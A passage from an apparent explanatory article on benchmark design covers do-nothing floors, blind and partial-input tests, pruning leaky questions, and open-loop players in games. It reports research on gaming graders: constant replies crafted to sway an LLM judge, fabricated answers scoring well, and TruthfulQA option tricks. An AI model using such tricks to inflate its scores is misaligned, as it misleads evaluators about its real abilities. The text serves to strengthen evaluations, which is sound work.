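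The study also classified the graders of nine benchmarks. Six mainly check the outcome, such as the final answer or the state of a database. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard checks whether a software call matches a specification, ToolBench relies on a model judge, and ComtradeBench checks format and self-description. On ComtradeBench and ToolBench, a fabricated answer in the correct format can score as high as a true one. The study rated WebArena, AgentBench and OSWorld as mixed on this point.

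Some of these verdicts have much better evidence than others. Zhang and colleagues ran prepared submissions through four of the graders and classified the other five by reading their code. For the function-calling test, they tried five submissions on each of 400 questions, and the grader accepted all 400 correct ones and rejected all 1,600 faulty ones. For GAIA, a test of general assistants, they tried only five invented answers, and all failed.

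τ-bench did well on this check, since its grader gave 0 to a run with one corrupted database entry. Yet Zhang and colleagues also found that doing nothing passes 5 of its 115 shop tasks, or 4.3 percent. (That is a little below the 6 percent in the earlier study, possibly because of a difference in versions.) They did not try the airline tasks, where the problem is far worse. A designer needs both the empty submission and the invented one, because a grader that catches one can miss the other.

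None of this takes much computing. The full audit of three benchmarks made no model calls and finished in seconds, although each benchmark needed 111 to 196 lines of code written specifically for it.

### Constant replies and model judges

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how well models follow instructions. A language model judge compares an entrant's answers to 805 prompts with a reference model's, and the entrant's score is its share of wins, corrected for answer length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered "null models", which give the same reply to every prompt.

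The researchers' first replies praised themselves or asked for a good mark, and won less than 1 percent of the comparisons. A text they then wrote to sway the judge won 76.8 percent. An automated search for improvements raised that to 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best real model whose result the benchmark's maintainers had verified. The search used a public set of other prompts, so it didn't need access to the test prompts. The length correction, meant to stop models from winning by being long-winded, added nearly 10 points to this short text's score.

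A designer who had tried a few ordinary constant replies would have recorded a floor of under 1 percent and stopped looking. A floor score is only the score of the best trivial entrant tried so far, and a clever constant reply can score far higher with a model judge than with an answer key. Finding the text took many queries to the judge, but anyone could then submit it without repeating the search.

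In a checklist published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues advise designers to separate the entrant's text clearly from the judge's instructions, remove anything in it that resembles an instruction, and check the judge's verdicts against fixed rules where possible. They also found that WebArena was still pasting the agent's reply straight into the judge's prompt, with nothing to separate the two. The 2024 experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, so the 86.5 percent doesn't carry over to a test with a newer judge. The designer of such a test would have to repeat the experiment.

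### Correcting a score for the floor

If *s* is an entrant's score and *f* is the floor, both as fractions of the maximum, the usual correction is

(*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

The corrected score is the share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score that the entrant has closed. An agent that passes half of τ-bench's airline tasks has *s* = 0.50. With the silent agent's 0.38 as the floor, its corrected score is 0.12/0.62, or about 0.19. Using the score of the agent that outputs all the data raises the floor to 0.40 and lowers the corrected score to 0.17.

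Suppose an entrant knows a share *k* of the answers and gets a fraction *f* of the rest right by luck. Its score is then *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*f*, and solving for *k* gives the formula. The model in the earlier example worked out 60 of 100 answers, guessed on the other 40 four-option questions, and scored 70. The correction gives 0.60, the share it had worked out.

Correcting for the floor can change the order of entrants when a leaderboard averages several tests, though not on a single test. The correction multiplies each point above the floor by 1.6 on the airline tasks, but by only 1.06 on the shop tasks. Suppose one model scores 50 percent on the airline tasks and 60 on the shop tasks, while another scores 42 and 70. The second has the higher raw average, 56 against 55, but the first is ahead after correction, 38 against 37.

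*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) averages corrected scores in this way over three labelling tasks. It fills in any missing predictions with uninformative ones, such as an empty string or a confidence of 0.5. Its baseline is the score of a file containing only these uninformative predictions, so an agent that delivers nothing gets exactly 0.

The correction is misleading when a do-nothing strategy earns its points on particular tasks and an active entrant can fail those tasks. On τ-bench, a silent agent always passes the same 19 airline tasks, but an agent that grants a forbidden refund in one of them fails that task. The two numbered agents below are invented.

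| Entrant | Passed, of the 19 tasks that silence passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Score | Corrected score (*f* = 0.38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent agent | 19 | 0 | 38% | 0 |
| Outputs all the data | 19 | 1 | 40% | 0.03 |
| Agent 1 | 19 | 6 | 50% | 0.19 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 0.19 |

Agent 1 can do little more than refuse what it should refuse, and it passed only 6 of the 31 tasks that call for action. Agent 2 passed 81 percent of those tasks but never turns down a request that it should refuse. Both have a corrected score of 0.19, which matches only Agent 1's pass rate on the tasks that call for action. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately is much more informative than any single corrected score.

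The correction also magnifies noise. For a score of 50 percent on 50 tasks, it widens the margin of error from about 14 points to about 22. If the floor is 100 percent, as on FieldWorkArena, the formula divides by zero because there is no range above the floor left to measure.

### Publishing the floor

A do-nothing agent's score belongs in the same table as the models' scores. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for developers includes reporting trivial agents' scores, but when they applied it to ten benchmarks, OSWorld and KernelBench were among those with no such result. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of construction-finance agents, reports that a "no-op" agent, which changes nothing, scored 0.00 on all forty tasks. Expense is no reason to leave out a do-nothing agent, since running three real models five times each on those tasks cost $5.14 in total.

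A floor of 0 is reassuring only if a good entrant can score well, because a broken grader that fails everybody would produce the same floor. CFAgentBench therefore also ran a reference solution, which scored 1.0 on every task. *BIABench* (2026), which tests the analysis of microscope images, similarly graded the true answers as if an agent had submitted them, and then graded a submission containing no analysis. The true answers scored about 1.0 on every task that had an answer file, and the submission without analysis got an outcome score of 0 on every task.

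For tests without a natural zero, a designer can publish a range of simple scripts for comparison. *StoreBench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated online shop, uses six, from one that does nothing to one that tries every exploit the developers know of and have closed. The pass mark is halfway between the scores of the two best honest scripts. One of the weaker scripts ships everything and makes no decisions. It never reaches the pass mark, but it typically gets 65 percent of the best script's score. Without that comparison, a reader might mistake the same score from a model for a decent result.

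The designer should run trivial entrants through the same harness and grader as the models, with the same limits on time and attempts. The designer should also publish every trivial entrant tried, with its score, its number of runs, and the tasks it passed, so that others can try to find a better one. The best trivial score should be measured again whenever the tasks or the grader change. For τ-bench's airline tasks, a useful report would read: "Agent 1 passed 25 of 50 tasks. The best trivial entrant, which outputs all the data, passed 20."

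## Hiding the question or the picture

Every constant answer can fail on a test that still leaks, because the wording of the options or the habits of the question writers give the right answers away. A partial-input test looks for these leaks. The designer hides something the task should require, such as the question or the picture, gives an entrant whatever is left, and checks how far above chance it scores. (Games have an equivalent, in which the player follows a fixed schedule of actions without looking at the state of play.)

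The entrant can be a strong model, as long as part of the input is hidden from it. Its score under this condition, called the blind score, rarely tops a leaderboard, so this check seldom finds a complete cheap winning strategy. But the blind score does show how much of an ordinary score an entrant could get without the hidden part.

### Early versions

The idea is older than today's language models. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives early examples from visual question answering. The makers of the VQA benchmark reported how well a model did when given only the question. On another benchmark, Visual7W, models given only the question and the candidate answers were competitive with models that were also given the picture.

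Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied the check to SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The first sentence in each pair, the premise, is a photo caption. The entrant decides whether the second, the hypothesis, is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote three hypotheses for each caption. In one example, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock.

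| Label the worker had to produce | Hypothesis, in short | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | At least three people are on the dock | Make a number or a gender vaguer |
| Possibly true | She sells sticks to support her family | Add a purpose |
| Definitely false | She is not taking money for them | Add "not" |

A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs in the hypothesis, without access to the premise, got 67 percent of the labels right. Always giving the most common label gets 34 percent, so the classifier closed half the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

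Gururangan and colleagues then tested full models on the items that this classifier got right and the items it got wrong. The best model scored 93 percent on the first group and 73 percent on the second, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But some items in the first group are easy for good reasons, since anyone who knows that a dog is an animal can solve them. A model that used only the classifier's cues would also have failed almost all of the second group.

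### What counts as chance

A blind score is hard to interpret without the right baseline. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed models only the answer options from four-option questions in Ukraine's qualifying exam for appeal-court judges. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on 8,128 of these questions, which is too far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing to be luck. But the model chose option A 92 percent of the time, and always choosing A would have scored 29 percent.

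To correct for this, Ovcharov calculates the score each model would get from its habit alone, by multiplying how often the model picks each position by how often the right answer is there and adding up the four products. Llama's habit alone would score 28.7 percent, half a point below its blind score. GPT-5.6's habit alone would score 25.0 percent, and its blind score was 51.5 percent, so more than 26 points came from the content of the options.

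Moving the right answer through all four positions in turn also removes the effect of a model's habit of favoring certain positions, without having to estimate it. If a model ignores the content, its score with the answer at each position is how often it picks that position. The four scores then add up to 100 percent and average exactly 25, however strongly the model favors one position. On 400 questions, GPT-5.6 averaged 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which strongly prefers the last position, averaged 36.

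Repeated runs help to separate tasks whose wording gives away the answer from lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 522 visual tasks, reports three runs of a model without the pictures. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Random guessing on two-way questions would give a ratio of 7 to 1 (7/8 of the tasks against 1/8), so most of the passes look like luck. The wording of one task did give away its answer. The task asks what recent process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, and the model suggested a flash flood without seeing the picture.

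### TruthfulQA without its questions

Many researchers use a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA instead of the main one, because a program can grade it. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed how to answer that version with the questions hidden. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI researcher Alex Turner.)

One trick is to pick the odd one out. A question about what happens if you stare at your own handsome reflection in a lake has six options:

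- nothing happens
- you fall in the lake (twice, in different words)
- you die
- you drown
- you fall in love with yourself

Five of the six options predict that something will happen, and the sixth is correct. The authors had written many of the answers as paraphrases of each other to help grade free-form replies, and this pattern is a side effect of reusing those paraphrases as options.

The second trick is to discard any option that implies another. For example, "Jesus turned water into wine" implies "It is possible to turn water into wine", so the first can't be the only right answer if both are options.

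A small decision tree applies both tricks and guesses among the options that remain. If the tricks were applied perfectly, it would score 79.6 percent on the 256 questions that Turner labelled by hand, compared with 22.4 percent for random guessing and about 81 percent for the best model result at the time. Turner notes that the 79.6 may be slightly too high, because Alex Cloud pointed out a logical flaw in the original version of the second trick. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged which options implied others and which looked odd, the tree scored 66.6 percent, still more than the 60 percent GPT-4 scored at its release. With GPT-4 as the reference entrant, this is a cheap winning strategy that takes two model calls.

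The TruthfulQA authors replied the same month with a version that has only two options, one right and one wrong, and tried to make the two similar in form and length. They also argued that older scores were probably sound, because models that used the tricks should have done better on the old version, with its extra options, yet nearly all models did better on the new one.

This comparison can rule out heavy use of the tricks but not light use. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of the questions without guessing. It should score 80 percent with two options, and about 69 percent on the old version if it guesses at random on the rest. If it applied both tricks perfectly to the rest, it would score about 92 percent on the old version, and we could detect the tricks because that is above 80. But if the tricks only doubled its success rate on those questions, from 22 to 45 percent, it would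 score 78 percent, which is still below 80.

The answer options in the new version also often give away the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two options without seeing the question. It was right 83 percent of the time on questions it had not trained on.

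It is hard to know how much of that 83 percent reflects a fault in the benchmark. Many TruthfulQA options are complete statements, so a model that knows water cannot be turned into wine can recognise the true one without the question. That is close to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) describes a way to avoid this problem by using a classifier too simple to have the target ability, so that any correct answers it gives must come from other means.

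Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, did this for the two-option version. Their classifier knows six things about an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how varied the vocabulary is

They combined these features with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. They trained the model on four-fifths of the 790 pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set once. The model correctly labelled 68.9 percent of the answers as true or false, compared with 50 percent by chance.

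They also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true answer a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three true answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff score for calling an answer true. For TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.715.

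Most of the signal comes from negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, and removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues accept that this is partly legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that nothing happens. A score of 68.9 percent is also not a winning one, since TruthfulQA describes the best model it tested as near human level on this version. But a model that merely tends to say "no" will look more truthful than it is.

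The same six features work far better on HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers, where they reach an AUC of 0.973. Its invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has 14,900 test examples, 10,000 of which come from HaluEval QA and have the same leak.

### Training on the test set

Brown and colleagues point out that an ordinary blind test shows only what a model can already answer without looking. An entrant might do much better after studying similar questions. Their Test-set Stress-Test measures how much better, for benchmarks with pictures or video, by training on the test itself:

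1. Split the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers in four of the folds, without any pictures.
3. Score it on the fifth fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it depends on how close the answer is.
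4. Repeat with each fold in turn as the one left out, so that every question gets a bias score from a model that never trained on it.
5. Average the bias scores, and subtract what the same model scored before this training.

The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions. The table gives the main results in percent. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding. The last column is plain accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

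| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (objects and distances in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in pictures) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
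| MMStar (questions selected to need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, and the answers have obvious regularities. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

MMStar is the control because its makers had already removed questions that language models could answer without the picture, so a sound probe should find little there. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so the ordinary blind test alone would have suggested that the two were equally sound. After training, the VSI-Bench score rose by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by only 5.4.

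The gains depend on the metric and vary between runs. On MMMU, the gain is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the right option but +5.4 when measured by accuracy, the same as the control, so it is safer to conclude that there is little to learn than that there is nothing to learn. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs.

A designer also has to keep answers from leaking between folds. Several VSI-Bench questions can be about the same room, so a model that trains on one may learn something about another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room in one fold, the language model's gain barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.0 points. But the score of a second, simpler probe, a random forest using hand-picked features of each question, fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent. They also suggest shuffling the correct answers in the left-out fold and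 checking that no feature changes, because any feature that changes must have been calculated from those answers.

### Knowledge and regularities

Subtracting the score before training is meant to separate two ways of answering without looking. With a knowledge shortcut, the model uses what it learned in its original training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. With a statistical shortcut, it uses a regularity of this test, such as how often the answer is "2". On MMMU, GPT-4o answers more than half of the multiple-choice questions blind, while a smaller model learns little from the other folds. Brown and colleagues therefore attribute most of the blind success on MMMU to knowledge. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, which fits this explanation, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat.

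The type of shortcut affects which models benefit. A knowledge shortcut automatically helps any model that knows enough. A statistical shortcut mostly helps models trained on similar data, which is easy to produce when the questions come from templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with the VSI-Bench templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. A developer who saw only the first number could easily have thought the model had become much better at understanding space.

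Some shortcuts can come from either prior knowledge or the benchmark itself. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 centimetres in their longest dimension and hardly vary, so a model can know their size already or learn it from the other folds. The subtraction classifies such facts by what the tested model already knew. With a more knowledgeable model, more of them would count as prior knowledge.

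Leading models can now answer many visual test questions without the picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when they had no image, with medical benchmarks towards the top of the range. This ratio slightly overstates how well the models do without images, because it counts lucky guesses. A model that scores 80 percent with the picture and 60 percent without it has kept 75 percent of its accuracy, but on four-option questions it has kept only 64 percent of its lead over chance.

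Adding answer options doesn't necessarily stop a model from answering without the question. MMLU is a general knowledge test with four options per question, and its successor MMLU-Pro has up to ten, many of the extra ones written by a language model. Given only the options, Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model scored 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10. Corrected for chance, the score rises from 19 to 34 percent. Before fine-tuning, the same model scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro this way, so an ordinary blind test, without fine-tuning, would have missed much of the information in the options.

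### Removing the guessable questions

Once every question has a bias score, the most biased ones can be deleted. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it on several datasets. AFLite uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on different random parts of the data and counts how often they correctly predict the answer to each item they did not train on. It deletes the most predictable items and repeats the process on the rest, because each deletion changes how predictable the remaining items are.

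On SNLI, AFLite kept about a sixth of the training examples, and the accuracy of a strong model, RoBERTa, fell from 92.6 to 62.6 percent. Keeping the same number at random lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points, so the smaller dataset explains little of the fall. The selection might explain some of it, because deleting the items that classifiers find easy lowers scores whether or not those items contain a shortcut. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 percent, which suggests that some of the deleted items were simply easy.

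The gap between an entrant's full score and its blind score is a better measure of success, because deleting easy questions lowers both scores while deleting leaky ones mainly lowers the blind score. Brown and colleagues use this gap to judge their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, which follows AFLite's loop but ranks questions by their Stress-Test bias scores.

Namjoo and colleagues' method, Audit-Prune, scores each pair of answers by adding up the differences between them in the six features. It counts only differences that point the same way as in the whole dataset, and weights each by how much the classifier relies on that feature. It deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier, and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. Then it restores any deleted pair that doesn't push the AUC back above that limit. On TruthfulQA, it restored 89 pairs.

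In the table, "gap" is the full score minus the blind score, in points. The VSI-Bench rows use the fine-tuned video model.

| Method and test | Questions kept | Before and after | Random removal at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune, TruthfulQA | 476 of 790 | AUC 0.715 → 0.528 | 0.715 |
| Hand-written filters, VSI-Bench | 2,362 of 5,130 | Gap 12.4 → 16.7 | 12.4 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type, VSI-Bench | about 2,360 of 5,130 | Gap 12.4 → 14.1 to 14.7 | 12.2 to 12.4 |
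| Iterative Bias Pruning, MMMU | 800 of 900 | Gap 6.7 → 7.5 | 6.7 on average |

The last column shows the effect of removing questions at random. On MMMU, pruning widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. When Brown and colleagues instead removed 100 random questions, and repeated this a thousand times, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so the pruning had no detectable effect beyond that of random removal. On VSI-Bench, both methods beat random removal, and the hand-written filters beat the algorithm. The filters cut the model's blind score from 44.7 to 32.0 percent, while its score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7.

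The fall in AUC on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than it seems, because Audit-Prune keeps removing pairs until that same AUC is low enough. The fall does show that Audit-Prune could reach its target without deleting most of the test. When AFLite cut the test to the same size, 476 pairs, the AUC was 0.603.

Pruning largely preserved the ranking of models. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the full and the pruned test was 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961, and 8 percent of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set. The models range from the tiny DistilGPT-2 to one with 14 billion parameters, and models that far apart are easy to keep in order. The effect on closely matched models near the top would be more informative. The order ought to change if some models had been using the cues more than others, so a perfect match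 isn't the goal.

### What removal costs

Pruning a benchmark makes its scores noisier because fewer questions remain. For the same accuracy, the margin of error is about 29 percent wider on the pruned TruthfulQA than on the full version, and about 47 percent wider on the pruned VSI-Bench.

The loss is also uneven across categories. Audit-Prune kept 1 of TruthfulQA's 10 politics questions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition, but all 11 about the speaker's location. The VSI-Bench filters removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and 2 percent of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered version as a separate test and advise against substituting it directly for the original.

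Different probes also select different questions. Brown and colleagues removed 200 questions from VSI-Bench when they pruned it with the language model, and 1,000 when they used the random forest. Only 68 questions were in both sets, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 39.

Deleting examples can even create cues. Gururangan and colleagues warn that if a designer deletes every "definitely false" hypothesis containing the word "no", an entrant can learn that "no" rules out that label. GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Its makers had reduced how well models could do from the endings alone, but a model fine-tuned by Chandak and colleagues scored 93 percent on it that way, compared with 87 percent on HellaSwag.

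Filtering out the questions that one model can answer blind can leave many that other models still answer correctly, as Ovcharov's judges' exam shows. Ovcharov started with 11,990 questions, showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options of each question eight times, in random orders, and deleted any question that it got right five or more times. This left the 8,128 questions on which GPT-5.6 scored 51.5 percent blind. Haiku's blind score fell from 38.3 percent to 20.4 percent, so by that measure the filter had worked, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 49.3 percent on the remaining questions. Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive.

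Rewriting the wrong options didn't work well either. Ovcharov replaced them with right answers to other questions, so that every option was real law, and Sonnet 4.6's blind score fell from 38.6 percent to 16.8. Ovcharov considers a score that far below chance just as exploitable, because an entrant can avoid the option it finds most plausible and guess among the rest. With four options, though, this strategy would score only about 28 percent.

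LEXam, which uses questions from Swiss law exams, held up best with the question hidden, and its format differs from that of the other exams. The choices in its four-option questions are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question, so on their own they give a model nothing to recognise. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8 percent without the question.

### Hidden cues and unused ones

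A test can still have a shortcut even if models score at chance when part of the input is hidden. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset built to show this, with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. In a simplified version, each sentence contains either "red" or "blue", and the right label is "true" whenever the colours match. A model that sees only one sentence does no better than chance, but a model that sees both can get every label right by comparing the colours, without understanding either sentence.

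*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high blind score shows that a cue exists, "not that models use it". One way to test whether they do is to write new items in which the cue points to the wrong answer. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true one is a bare statement. They then trained classifiers on top of nine existing language models to recognise true answers, using either the full TruthfulQA or the pruned version.

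With Llama-3.2-3B as the base, the classifier trained on the full version got 26.7 percent of the reversed pairs right, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The one trained on the pruned version got 45.0 percent. On 131 ordinary pairs, the two scored about the same, 63.4 and 61.1 percent. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs after pruning, so training on the original TruthfulQA can clearly teach a model to rely on cues that fail on those pairs. But most models on a leaderboard answer the questions without being trained on them, and may not rely on the same cues. A designer would have to test them on the reversed pairs too to find out.

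## Hiding the state of the game from the player

A game, or any task with many steps, should require the player to look at what has happened before choosing its next action. A designer can test this by hiding the current state, so that the player has to use an open-loop policy, which is a fixed schedule of actions that it follows whatever happens. A closed-loop policy chooses each action after seeing the current state. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the open-loop problem is much simpler, because the player only has to find one action per time step.

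### Why a memorised sequence can win

An environment is deterministic if the same start and the same actions always lead to the same result. If someone records the actions of the best closed-loop player in such a game, anyone who repeats them from the same start will pass through the same states and get the same score. They don't need to see the state of the game to do this, even if the original player needed to see it to find those actions.

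A game might have twenty rooms, each with one safe door, one trap, and a sign showing which is which. If the safe doors never change, a player can win every time by memorising them. If the designer tosses a coin before every game to choose the safe door in each room, a player who reads the signs still always wins, but one who follows a fixed list wins only about once in a million games.

### Building an open-loop player

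The easiest way to get an open-loop player is to record a good entrant's actions and replay them. *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) describes this test in an experiment where an agent learned to increase the drag in a real fluid flow. The researchers replayed each recorded sequence five times without observations, and the average drag was similar to that under live control, although observations had greatly helped the agent find the policy. They caution that similar averages under matched, stabilised conditions don't rule out a role for feedback.

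A more thorough test is to train a player with an ordinary learning algorithm but give it only the current step number. Training can find a fixed schedule of actions that works tolerably well across many variations of the game, where a recording of one episode would fail. A failed replay therefore isn't enough to show that a player needs to see the state of the game.

Some tasks don't even need a full schedule of actions, because the right actions repeat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), agents chose the first 15 actions of simulated movement tasks normally, and then a program with no access to observations continued the sequence from the pattern of earlier actions. In two running tasks, a program based on LZ4, an ordinary file compression algorithm, did almost as well as a trained neural network at continuing the sequence.

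### Atari games and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment lets AI agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an early home console with no source of true randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that some games updated a pseudo-random number on every frame, including the title screen. The game therefore varied with how long a human waited before pressing start, but a program that always starts on the same frame gets the same game every time.

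*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits the fact that the same actions always produce the same result. It records the sequences of actions it has tried and their scores, and mostly repeats the best one, with an occasional random action to look for something better. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

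Machado and colleagues addressed this with "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25 percent chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the player keeps requesting the new action, the chance of a delay of exactly *k* steps is 0.75 × 0.25^*k*, and the average delay is a third of a step. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) Such short delays have little effect on a player who is watching the game, but a schedule with 20 changes of action goes exactly as planned only 0.3 percent of the time.

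The table shows average scores without and with sticky actions. Sarsa and DQN are learning methods that use the screen as input, and DQN uses a deep neural network.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
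| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute led on two of the five games without sticky actions, but came last on all five with them. It did badly on Freeway even without them, so a deterministic game isn't always easy to memorise in the time allowed. Sticky actions reduced the Brute's score by 62 to 96 percent on four of the games, and Sarsa's by 10 to 20 percent on the same four. A drop as small as Sarsa's may only mean that the game has become harder.

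Other kinds of randomness work less well than randomly repeating the agent's previous action. Hausknecht and Stone tested three kinds, looking for one that would hurt an agent that had memorised the games but not one that had trained with some noise. Starting each game with a random number of idle steps hurt both agents. Replacing actions with random ones hurt the memorising agent badly, even at a rate of 1 in 200. Repeating the previous action also hurt it badly, and did the least harm to the other agent.

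Random starts also leave everything after the start deterministic. Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still perform well, presumably because they can recognise each start and look up a sequence of actions for it. Hausknecht and Stone point out that sticky actions, which repeat the player's last action, have no effect on a player that only ever uses one action. A designer who adds sticky actions therefore still needs to test the game with a player that holds down a single button.

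### StarCraft without a view of the battlefield

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of 14 small battles, called maps, in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Researchers use SMAC to test whether agents can cooperate when each has only part of the information.

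In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) used two standard learning algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train open-loop agents, which saw only the time step and their own identity. On several maps, the open-loop MAPPO agents won as often as agents with the usual observations, and on others they won less often but still frequently. At least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on all but four maps.

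On the map 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing, but open-loop QMIX did well. If the researchers had tried only MAPPO, they would have wrongly concluded that the map requires agents to watch the battle.

SMAC can still be hard, because a good sequence of actions, such as one in which all the units attack the same enemy together, can be difficult to discover. But on many maps a high win rate shows that an algorithm can find a good sequence, not necessarily that its agents can respond to what they see.

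SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' new version of SMAC, randomises the unit types and starting positions in each battle. Each unit's type is drawn from three possibilities, so a team of five has 3^5 = 243 possible line-ups. The agents' units start either scattered on one side, with the enemies in mirror-image positions, or in the centre, with the enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges that depend on the type of unit.

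Open-loop agents then failed to learn a good policy on any map, including those where ordinary agents won often. This test used only MAPPO, which had failed to find the open-loop solution on 2c_vs_64zg. Random units and positions make it much less likely that MAPPO missed a solution again, but an open-loop QMIX run would have strengthened the evidence.

Later papers broadly support the repair. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) says that results from several groups confirm SMACv2's complexity. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a different repair, MessySMAC, which adds noise to what the agents see and varies the starting states more.

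Researchers still use the original SMAC maps. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) reports that, on these maps, agents that send each other messages had win rates 13 to 15 points higher than an earlier method's. One of the maps used, 3s_vs_5z, is not among the four where open-loop agents failed. On a map like that, some of the gain could come from finding a better sequence of actions rather than from sending useful messages.

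### Hiding the past

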